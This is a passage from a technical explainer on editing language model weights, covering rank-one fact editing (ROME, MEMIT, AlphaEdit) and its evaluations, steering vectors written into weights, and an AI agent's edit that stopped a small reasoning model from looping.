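Write C for KKᵀ, and assume that it has an inverse. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Substituting this into W′k = v gives Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k), and therefore

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Here v − Wk is the difference between the value we want and the one the memory returns now, and kᵀC⁻¹k is a single number. The update is a column times a row, so all its rows are multiples of one another, which is what "rank one" means. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use this regularity to identify the edited layer, and how to identify the kind of fact that was changed from the edited weights.

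For a small example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that the memory returns every key unchanged. We want k = (1, 0) to return v = (0, 2). Then v − Wk = (−1, 2), the denominator is 1, and

W′ = [1 0; 0 1] + [−1 0; 2 0] = [0 0; 2 1].

As intended, W′k = (0, 2). But the edit also changes the output for the related key (0.6, 0.8). The old matrix returned (0.6, 0.8) for this key, and the new one returns (0, 2·0.6 + 0.8) = (0, 2), the value we wanted only for k. If k stands for the Space Needle and the related key for another landmark in Seattle, the new matrix returns Paris as the location of both. For the key (0, 1), which is perpendicular to k, it still returns (0, 1).

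In general, the edit changes the output for any other key q by

(v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The side effect depends on how much q overlaps with k, measured through C⁻¹. C reduces the change for keys common in ordinary text. Suppose the sample contained (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) nine times. The same edit would then send (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.51, 0.98), much closer to its original output. However, it would send (0, 1) to about (0.64, −0.28), so the damage moves to a rarer key.

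### The original results

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for an editor to insert. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. They also checked reworded prompts, and neighbouring subjects for which the old answer should remain more likely. These are the results for 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL:

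| Editor | New answer preferred | Same, with reworded prompts | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only one of these editors whose edits both carried over to new wordings and left most neighbouring facts unchanged. The percentages don't show that its edits were weaker on reworded prompts, where the new answer's average lead over the old one was 63 percentage points, compared with 98 on the original prompt. Fifteen volunteers judged ROME's text to be consistent with the new fact more often than text from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

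Meng and colleagues also acknowledged that an edit works in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is in Seattle" does not change the model's answer when someone asks for Seattle's iconic landmark. They presented ROME as a tool for understanding how models store facts, and did not intend it for large-scale use.

### Does it matter where the fact is stored?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence that they knew where and how a model stores facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the claim about where, using individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completes correctly, and applied ROME to each at nine different layers. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact.

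They found almost no such relationship. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, edits did slightly worse on facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). Many facts appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the range usually edited, yet edits within that range still changed them.

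The 0.1% is less striking than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation was therefore between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT (a successor to ROME) and two kinds of fine-tuning, and tried erasing or strengthening a fact instead of changing it. Layer choice explained much less of the variation in these tests, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the model was edited to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, a task that closely imitates the tracing procedure.

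Hase and colleagues credit tracing with revealing the role of MLPs at the subject's last token, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds the same location in models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right, though editing them gets less reliable as the new answer gets longer. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, in which case an edit should work in many of them. Hase's results fit that conjecture but not the idea that one has to find a fact before changing it. They also mean that a successful edit is weak evidence about where the original fact was. Some users now skip the search. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026) uses ROME to edit moral judgements at a software library's default layer.

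### Facts that should change too

If Lionel Messi joins a different team, he may also play in a different league and live in a different country. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) collected 5,000 edits with questions about such consequences. For example, they asked whether a model edited to give the musician Prince a new sibling also treats Prince as that person's sibling, and whether it can name the new sibling's profession. They also asked about facts that should stay the same, such as who Prince's mother and other siblings are.

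Three editing methods, tried on five language models, usually changed the fact itself but did poorly on most tests of its consequences. Larger models did better. Putting the new fact in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged worked best, though this also left considerable room for improvement. A later paper, *ChainEdit* (2025), still calls logical consequences the hardest category.

The formula explains this failure. A rank-one edit changes other outputs in proportion to the overlap between their keys and k, whether or not the edited fact logically implies those changes. A new sibling's name may have a key almost perpendicular to Prince's, so the model's answer about the sibling stays the same, while its answer about an unrelated musician with a similar key may change. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise argues that unwanted side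 effects come mainly from similarity between a model's internal representations. Because both errors depend on key overlap, making the edit stronger or weaker can't fix both.

### Many facts at once

Meng and colleagues extended ROME to many facts with MEMIT, short for "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer". It spreads the change over several layers and solves for thousands of facts together. Let K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and K₀ the keys of facts to preserve. As Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write it for one layer, the update is

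Δ = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

This minimises the squared errors on new and old facts together. For a single fact, it is ROME's update with 1 added to the denominator. In the example with W and K₀K₀ᵀ equal to the identity, the output for k would move only halfway to its target, to (0.5, 1). Unlike ROME, which fits its one new fact exactly, MEMIT balances errors on the new facts against errors on the old ones.

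The balance gets harder to keep when someone edits the same model again and again. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) inserted each of four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, one statement at a time. With ROME, new edits at first succeeded almost every time, but the models got steadily worse at recalling neighbouring facts and at ordinary language tasks. They also slowly forgot earlier edits, even though no two edits had the same subject. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit would disable the model. After that edit, the model forgot nearly everything inserted so far, few new edits worked, and it failed the language tasks. On average, these disabling edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. MEMIT also caused gradual forgetting followed by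 sudden failure.

Gupta and Anumanchipalli, with Sidharth Baskaran, later traced the sudden collapse to a fault in ROME's software. The original code used two different keys in the update formula. With a single key, the denominator kᵀC⁻¹k is always positive, but with two it can come close to zero and make the update enormous, which would explain the disabling edits. In *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), they report that their corrected version, r-ROME, preserves GPT-J's performance on other tasks over long sequences of edits, though the edits themselves are slightly less successful. The correction does not remove the interference between overlapping keys, so it addresses the sudden phase better than the gradual one.

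### Editing only in unused directions

AlphaEdit tries to prevent the gradual damage with a stricter rule, which is that an update must have no effect at all on the keys in K₀. Fang and colleagues estimate these keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and find the directions that the keys hardly use. (Formally, these are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.01.) A matrix P projects any vector onto these directions, so PK₀ ≈ 0. Replacing the update Δ by ΔP then gives

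(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀,

and the preserved facts keep their values. With a true null space, where PK₀ is exactly zero, the two sides are equal.

In the small example, suppose we want to preserve the key (0.6, 0.8). The only perpendicular direction is (−0.8, 0.6), so P = [0.64 −0.48; −0.48 0.36]. The smallest permitted update that still sends k to (0, 2) gives W′ = [0 0.75; 2 −0.5]. The three versions of the edit compare as follows:

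| Key | Before the edit | C is the identity | (0.6, 0.8) common in the sample | (0.6, 0.8) preserved exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) | (0.51, 0.98) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, −0.28) | (0.75, −0.5) |

The output for the protected key is unchanged, but the output for (0, 1), which wasn't protected, has changed even more. With only two dimensions, the change has no other direction to go in. A real layer has thousands, so the problem is milder but doesn't disappear. AlphaEdit also penalises large updates, and when the edited key lies mostly in the protected directions, it can use only the small part that lies outside them. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the edit is then weak.

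Fang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits to Meta's Llama 3 8B. The model then preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. On GPT-J, however, MEMIT reached 98.6%, so the size of AlphaEdit's advantage depends heavily on the model. Despite AlphaEdit's guarantee, the share of neighbouring facts that Llama kept fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, though it fell further with MEMIT, to 51.6%.

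The guarantee covers only keys from the sample, and even for those it is approximate, because real keys have small components in nearly every direction. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how much AlphaEdit changes the layer's output for facts it should preserve in Llama 3 8B. The change grew with the number of edits and was often larger than MEMIT's. According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), several newer methods try to limit this change, some by updating the protected directions as editing continues.

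*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits and then extended the test to 10,000. The table gives the percentage of edits for which the model preferred the new answer.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
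| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

A model that chose between the old and new answers at random would score about 50%. All four models are close to that at 5,000 edits, so the protection has a limit. GPT-J's recovery to 97.8% is strange, and Suresh and Hariharan do not know whether it is real or an error in the evaluation. On Llama 3 8B, performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by the end. The decline on such general tests was gradual, which is an improvement on the abrupt collapse seen with methods before AlphaEdit.

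The same study also tested newer model families. AlphaEdit had a 99.8% success rate on Qwen2.5-3B and did little harm to neighbouring facts. It reached only 45% on Google's Gemma-2-2B, probably because that model normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which changes the value that ROME-style methods meant to add. AlphaEdit also failed on Microsoft's Phi-3, but the unedited model already seemed to assign "Paris" and "Berlin" about equal probability as answers, so the test may be at fault.

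### Letting the edited model answer by itself

Suresh and Hariharan noticed that edited models with excellent scores were writing incoherent text. Replacing a faulty text-generation function helped the unedited models but not the edited ones, and they could not establish whether the remaining problem came from the code or from AlphaEdit. The usual scores could not have revealed the problem because they compare the probabilities of two answers, which doesn't require the model to write anything.

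Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such shortcuts matter. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. Earlier tests had suggested a success rate of about 96%. When Llama-2-7b-chat had to write its answers unaided after a single edit, the average was 38.5%. Two of the methods, GRACE and WISE, keep new facts in added modules and lowered the average, scoring 1.2% and 21.6%. The corrected version of ROME scored 58.5% on the same model and 69.1% on Llama 3 8B.

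Two practices in earlier tests explain most of the gap. One is teacher forcing, in which the model sees the correct answer's earlier tokens before predicting the next one. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model gets the first name wrong, it still sees "Horacio" before predicting the surname. The other is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer. On 3,000 of the questions, ROME's success rate on Llama 3 8B was 95.4% with this cut-off and 47.8% when the model had to stop by itself. For example, one edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics but then kept repeating his name.

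The edit may not have caused all of that drop, because a model that hasn't been trained as an assistant often keeps writing after it has answered. When Yang and colleagues added instructions to the prompt, the figure fell less, from 78.3% to 55.6%. But users see the whole answer, so the lower figures better indicate whether an edit is useful.

Repeated edits did far worse under these conditions. After 1,000 edits, made one at a time, ROME's success was 0.1% on all three models tested, and MEMIT's was at most 0.2%. These tests used the corrected ROME, so fixing the software had not been enough. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, as it was designed to do, but no method reached 30% on Llama 3 8B at any batch size. A simple form of fine-tuning averaged 40.5% across the three models when edits were made one at a time, but the models lost most of their unrelated knowledge.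 Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, and they say their aim was to show flaws in the evaluation, not to rank every method.

Tests on somewhat newer models gave similar results. *ALOE* (2026) tested ROME and MEMIT on CounterFact with long series of edits and required exact answers. Both methods lost almost all their success on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper proposes a competing editor, so its comparison may not be neutral. Researchers are still trying to reduce the interference between edits. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), for example, makes each new value differ from the old one in fewer coordinates, so that separate edits overlap less.

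## Writing a steering direction into the weights

A steering edit, unlike a fact edit, changes how a model responds in general, for example by making its answers shorter or less sycophantic. It usually starts from a steering vector, a direction in the residual stream found by running the model on contrasting examples.

### From contrasting examples to a vector

To find such a vector, someone runs the model on pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest. They record the residual vector h at one layer each time and average the differences:

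s = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)].

For honesty, xᵢ⁺ might be a question followed by a true answer, and xᵢ⁻ the same question followed by a false one. Each subtraction removes what the two texts share, such as their topic, and averaging reduces differences specific to one pair. The operator then adds λs to the residual vector at that layer while the model generates text, where λ sets the strength.

This addition is the same for every input, so a bias can reproduce it. If a layer adds Wz to the residual stream, where W is the layer's last matrix and z is the input to that matrix, a bias of λs makes the layer add Wz + λs instead. Some models, such as Google's Gemma 3, have no bias there, and a matrix alone can't add a constant, because Wz is zero whenever z is zero.

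A change to the matrix can do something slightly different. Let d be the steering vector scaled to length 1. As Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, explain, replacing W by

W′ = W + a · d dᵀW

multiplies whatever the layer writes along d by 1 + a and leaves the rest of its output unchanged. Like ROME's fact edits, this is a rank-one update. For a two-dimensional example, let d = (1, 0), W = [3 4; 1 0] and a = 0.5, which gives W′ = [4.5 6; 1 0]. The table compares this edit with a bias of (2, 0).

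| Input z | Original output | With the bias | With W′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (5, 1) | (4.5, 1) |
| (4, −3) | (0, 4) | (2, 4) | (0, 4) |
| (−1, 0) | (−3, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−4.5, −1) |

Suppose a larger first coordinate makes the model's answer shorter. The bias pushes all three outputs towards a short answer by the same amount. The matrix edit scales up each output's existing first coordinate, so it pushes the first output further towards a short answer, leaves the second unchanged, and pushes the third further towards a long answer. It can't introduce the behaviour if the layer writes nothing to that coordinate.

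### Choosing heads and neurons

Most heads and neurons may have little to do with a given behaviour, so steering a whole layer can cause unnecessary damage. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use the steering vector to decide which ones to edit. Each attention head's output matrix, and each MLP neuron's output vector, gets its own update

ΔWᵢ = λᵢ v̂ k̂ᵢᵀ.

Here v̂ is the steering vector for that layer's attention or MLP output, scaled to length 1. The update changes the output only along v̂. The vector k̂ᵢ is Wᵢᵀv̂, also scaled to length 1, which makes the edit largest on inputs for which the component already writes strongly along v̂, in either direction. In the example above, Wᵀd is (3, 4), so k̂ is (0.6, 0.8), and a strength of λ = 2.5 gives the same W′.

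The strength depends on a score gᵢ, the cosine between v̂ and the component's output for its average input. A positive score means that the component tends to promote the behaviour, and a negative one that it tends to oppose it. Sun and colleagues choose the strengths that maximise

Σᵢ gᵢλᵢ − ρ(α Σᵢ |λᵢ| + ½(1 − α) Σᵢ λᵢ²),

where ρ and α control the size of the edits and how many components they affect. Each strength can be solved for separately. For a positive λᵢ, setting the derivative gᵢ − ρα − ρ(1 − α)λᵢ to zero gives λᵢ = (gᵢ − ρα) / (ρ(1 − α)), which is positive only if gᵢ is greater than ρα. Including negative scores, the solution is

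λᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · max(|gᵢ| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)).

With ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, for example, components with scores of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 get strengths of 1.5, 0 and −0.5.

The formula replaces gradient training, but the method still needs forward passes to find the steering vectors and the average inputs. Sun and colleagues also choose ρ (separately for heads and neurons) and α by testing many combinations on held-out data.

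They tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The steering vector came from the model's own answers, which another language model, QwQ-32B, had labelled as true or false. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the true answer a higher probability than a false one on 40.3% of questions before the edit and 53.1% after it. Its average score on tests of mathematics, programming and common sense fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. When Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the answers instead, truthfulness rose to 50.6% and the average score to 66.3%, so the gain doesn't depend on one labeller and the edit needn't reduce general ability. An adapted version of AlphaEdit, which edits a single layer, had no useful effect.

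The truthfulness score has a serious weakness, however, because a badly damaged model can score well on it. When Sun and colleagues set α to 0, which spreads the edit over nearly all components, Llama scored 0% on all three general tests but 58% on truthfulness, higher than with the successful edit. This was presumably because it had lost its preference for familiar false answers. Damage is a less likely explanation for the successful edit's score, since that edit kept most of the model's general ability, but a test in which the model writes its own answers would be more convincing.

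For reasoning length, the steering vector was the difference between the shortest 5% and the longest 5% of the model's solutions to school mathematics problems. The edit shortened the average reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 6,675 to 4,045 tokens on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, where the edited model still got 89.7% right. The loss of accuracy was clearer on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. One edited version averaged 3,467 tokens over four tests and got 44.4% on GPQA, while a variant that replaced k̂ with a different input direction averaged 5,351 tokens and got 67.5%.

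Run-time steering has such drawbacks too. Sun and colleagues report that, at equal general performance, Steer2Edit beat the strongest steering baseline by 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on reasoning length. The truthfulness edits mostly affected a few attention heads, while the reasoning edits were spread over many MLP neurons in many layers. This indicates where an edit works, but the behaviour may come from elsewhere, since Hase and colleagues found that these locations can differ for facts.

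### A prompt as a weight update

An instruction such as "answer briefly" also changes a model's activations, and we can express its effect as a change to the weights. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, build on an exact result from Dherin's earlier work. Let a be the vector that enters an MLP at some position without the instruction, and a + δ the vector with it. The MLP's first matrix W then computes W(a + δ) instead of Wa. The following rank-one patch has the same effect without the instruction:

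(W + Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖²) a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ),

because aᵀa = ‖a‖². Adding δ to the MLP's output bias supplies the part of the change that bypasses the MLP in the residual stream. The layer's output is then identical, however large δ is and whatever non-linear function the MLP uses. The result assumes that the MLP reads the vector directly, that its output has a bias, and that a isn't zero.

This exact patch has little practical use, because a and δ are different for every token and every prompt, and calculating δ requires running the model with the instruction that the patch is meant to replace. A reusable patch has to work for many tokens, which makes it approximate. The constant vector with the smallest total squared error over a set of examples is the average of their δᵢ. This average is a steering vector, so the theory gives a reason for averaging differences in activations. But if an instruction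 shifts one token's vector by (3, 0) and another's by (−1, 0), the average is (1, 0), which moves the second vector the wrong way.

For the matrix, Mazzawi and colleagues minimise Σᵢ ‖Maᵢ − Wδᵢ‖², which gives

M = (Σᵢ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

Unlike a constant, the matrix M can adapt to the input. As with stored facts, the fit can be exact if the aᵢ are perpendicular, but with more examples than dimensions, M usually can't fit them all exactly. With fewer examples than dimensions, the inverse doesn't exist and many matrices fit the examples equally well, so the examples don't determine what the patch will do to new inputs.

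The team tested the method on Gemma 3 1B, which required further approximations. The model normalises the vector before it enters the MLP and has no output bias, so they fitted a change to the MLP's output matrix that imitates the constant shift. After ten examples, the patched model could add or multiply three single-digit numbers without an instruction. Its best accuracy over ten update steps was 100% on 20 test problems. It was less successful at matching countries with their capitals, getting 47.6% right, compared with 79.0% for the original model with the instruction.

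Mazzawi and colleagues also wrote invented dictionaries into the weights and asked the model to look up entries. With the dictionary in the prompt, the original model always answered correctly. The patched model did nearly as well when the questions had the same wording as those used to compute the patch, but much worse with new wording:

| Dictionary entries | Same wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
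| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

New wording produces vectors that weren't among the aᵢ, and the fit gives no guarantee for those.

### How much the effect varies between prompts

A steering vector can work on average but still fail in many cases. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that steering vectors for several concepts stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) examined how steering effects vary for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. They computed each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 questions with two possible answers, only one of which showed the behaviour. They measured how much steering changed the difference between the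 two answers' logits.

Steering moved the gap in the intended direction on average but in the wrong direction for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable. A vector with no consistent effect would also move the gap the wrong way for about 50% of questions.

Steering worked better for behaviours where the individual differences in activations pointed in similar directions, and where the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. An operator can measure both before steering to help predict whether it will work. Vectors computed from different prompt formats performed about equally well even when they pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, so a vector that works is not necessarily the model's own representation of the behaviour.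 In a thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) argues that a constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. The experiments cover only one older model and multiple-choice questions.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds that popular steering methods poorly imitate what a successful prompt does to the activations. Steering works better when its strength varies from token to token, as we would expect from Mazzawi's exact patches, but prompting still works better for complex instructions. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also finds that prompting is better overall. Steering can match or beat prompting for the broadest requests, but falls further behind as the requested behaviour gets more specific.

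### Subtracting two fine-tunes

It is also possible to look for a direction among the weights themselves. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference, does this by fine-tuning two copies of a model. The training data are answers that the model wrote when a system prompt asked it to show a trait, such as sycophancy, or the opposite trait. The team removes the system prompt and trains one copy on each set, using LoRA adapters. If θ holds the original weights and θ₊ and θ₋ those of the two copies, the direction is

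w = (θ₊ − θ) − (θ₋ − θ) = θ₊ − θ₋,

and the edited model has the weights θ + λw. A negative λ reduces the trait. The subtraction removes changes that both copies have in common. For example, if training changes two weights by (3, 2) in one copy and (−1, 2) in the other, w is (4, 0). The shared change of 2, which might come from the format of the answers, is gone.

This method requires two runs of ordinary gradient training to obtain the direction. Only the final step, adding the direction to the weights, needs no training. Someone who has the direction can also add it to other models fine-tuned from the same original.

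The team compared the method with activation steering on sycophancy tests that differed more from the training examples than the tests in earlier work did. In its summary, the team calls activation steering surprisingly weak on these tests. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer, not just its tone. In another test, the team trained a model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user always suggested the right answer, then tested it with users who were always wrong. Weight steering was again better at reducing the sycophancy the model had learned.

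These results don't establish that directions in weights are better in general. The main comparison used only one way of finding activation vectors, and the team checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. A reader posted an informal repeat on a different trait in the comments on the summary. In that test, weight steering did better than a carefully written prompt but worse than eight activation-based methods.

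The same directions can also help someone inspect a fine-tuned model's weights. The team made a direction for "evil" behaviour and measured its cosine similarity with the weight changes from other fine-tunes. With a few exceptions, the similarity was higher for fine-tunes that had made a model broadly harmful. The team didn't need to find a prompt on which the model misbehaved. They acknowledge that it is unclear what an operator should do with a single number that may be unreliable.

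### Whether the behaviour lasts

People often fine-tune the models they download, which could undo an earlier edit. Glass and colleagues tested this on five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They found a direction for brevity by contrasting prompts with and without a request for a very short answer, and amplified it with the matrix edit described above, at a different strength in each layer. They then trained the edited models further on general data that had little to do with answer length. They used either supervised fine-tuning on example answers or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate model scores the answers.

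The table gives the average length in tokens of answers to 300 questions, each with a request to be brief.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised fine-tuning | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

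All five models still gave shorter answers after RLHF. After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models still did, but Qwen3 lost most of the effect and SOLAR's answers were as long as before the edit.

The edit itself remained after training. Glass and colleagues measured how far the strength of the weights along d had returned to its original value. It had returned 0.4% of the way on average across all 20 runs, half of which concerned a different behaviour, and never more than 0.1% in the brevity runs, even for SOLAR. Training changed the weights along d nearly three times as much as along a random direction, but these changes mostly didn't reverse the edit. In six runs on the other behaviour, the changes along d were almost perpendicular to the original weights along d, with an average cosine similarity of 0.071.

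The two-dimensional example shows how a behaviour can change while the edit stays intact. The edit turned the first row of W from (3, 4) into (4.5, 6). Suppose further training adds (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to the original row, making the row (3.7, 6.6). Its component along (3, 4) is still 7.5. But for the input (4, −3), the layer's output in the coordinate that controls brevity changes from 0 to 3.7 · 4 − 6.6 · 3 = −5, a strong push towards a long answer. Training can also change other matrices, for example so that later layers respond less to d. Glass and colleagues measured only the two kinds of matrix that contain the edit and did not trace how any model recovered its old behaviour.

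Another possible explanation for SOLAR's result is that supervised fine-tuning lengthens its answers with or without the edit, and that the edited copy still writes shorter answers than an unedited copy would. Glass and colleagues report no answer lengths for unedited copies after supervised fine-tuning. After RLHF, unedited copies of the models averaged 95.9 tokens compared with 59.4 for the edited ones, so the edit did keep answers short there. Under either explanation, finding the edit intact in the file doesn't show that the model's answers will be short. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training.

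## Stopping a small reasoning model from looping

The best-known result of the November 2026 study also came from editing a behaviour, in this case a fault. Qwen3.5-0.8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning, then an end-of-thinking token, and then its answer. In 93% of cases on the MATH-500 problems, it kept repeating pieces of its reasoning until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, without getting to an answer. GPT-6 Astra had the task of making the model better at mathematics, and it succeeded by stopping this looping.

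Kundu points out that the model's documentation warns of the looping, and Hindustan Times describes Astra's edit as the repair of a known bug. The looping is also easy to spot by reading a few answers. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, adds that 85 of the first 96 test answers hit the limit. The hard part was finding a small change to the weights that would end the loops and leave the rest of the model working.

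### Removing a direction from a weight matrix

Astra worked in Python with Qwen's weights and could run the model a limited number of times on practice problems from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. According to Kundu, Astra traced the looping to one direction that the MLPs of layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream. It then subtracted this direction from 64 columns of each MLP's output matrix.

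Each column of that matrix is the vector that one neuron writes. If neuron j has the output nⱼ and the column wⱼ, the MLP adds Σⱼ nⱼwⱼ to the residual stream. Let d be the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1. The MLP's output along d is then Σⱼ nⱼ(d · wⱼ), so d · wⱼ measures how strongly neuron j writes in that direction. To change this, we replace the column with

wⱼ′ = wⱼ − cⱼd.

Doing this for a set of neurons changes the MLP's output by −(Σⱼ cⱼnⱼ)d, where the sum covers the edited neurons. The change is always along d, and its size depends on how active those neurons are. Setting cⱼ = d · wⱼ stops neuron j from writing along d, because d · wⱼ′ = d · wⱼ − cⱼ = 0. A smaller cⱼ weakens the neuron's effect along d, and a larger one reverses it.

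For a two-dimensional example, let d = (0.6, 0.8), and let two neurons have the columns (5, 0) and (−4, 3). The first writes along d with a strength of 0.6 · 5 = 3, so its new column is (5, 0) − 3d = (3.2, −2.4). The other column is perpendicular to d and stays as it is. If the neurons' outputs are 2 and 1, the MLP used to add

2 · (5, 0) + 1 · (−4, 3) = (6, 3),

which has a component of 6 along d. It now adds (2.4, −1.8), which has a component of 0 along d. Along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), both vectors have a component of −3, so the edit has removed only what it was meant to remove.

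Both numbers in the edited column changed, because d has a non-zero entry in both coordinates. Qwen's columns have 1,024 numbers each, which gives

64 columns × 1,024 numbers × 2 layers = 131,072 weights.

The edit changes 131,072 weights, which is 0.016% of the rounded 800 million in news reports, or 0.017% of the 752,393,024 that Kundu counts. The direction (1,024 numbers) and one coefficient per column (128 numbers) determine all of these changes, so the edit is simpler than their count suggests.

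Removing d from every column would give W′ = W − d dᵀW, the matrix edit that Glass and colleagues used to steer for brevity, with a strength of −1. Astra edited only 64 of the 3,584 columns in each of the two layers. The remaining neurons, the attention heads and the other 22 layers can still write along d, so the edit weakens the signal without removing it. Editing so few columns probably also limits the side effects, since superposition makes it likely that the model uses d for ordinary text too. Kundu compares the edit to 2024 work by Arditi and colleagues, who traced a chat model's refusals to a single direction.

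Layers 15 and 19 are both among Qwen's six ordinary attention layers, which have direct access to any earlier token. Two layers picked at random would both be of this type about 5% of the time. A signal related to repetition might well appear in such layers, but their location is only a weak hint about how the loops arise.

### What Astra's edits achieved

The original study gave Astra three budgets of forward passes, each covering a batch of practice problems. The table shows the scores in per cent, as Kundu lists them. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

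| Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 93.0 |
| Edited with 10 passes | 12.3 | 25.7 | 49.0 | 87.2 |
| Edited with 25 passes | 14.1 | 25.1 | 39.9 | 86.4 |
| Edited with 50 passes | 48.1 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 33.1 |

Only the session with 50 passes, which took about 20.3 hours according to Инк, solved most of the problem. The table has one session per budget, so we can't tell whether Astra succeeded because of the extra passes or by chance. The IFEval score more than doubled with 10 passes, even though 87% of the MATH-500 answers were still running to the limit, so even a weak edit helped on IFEval.

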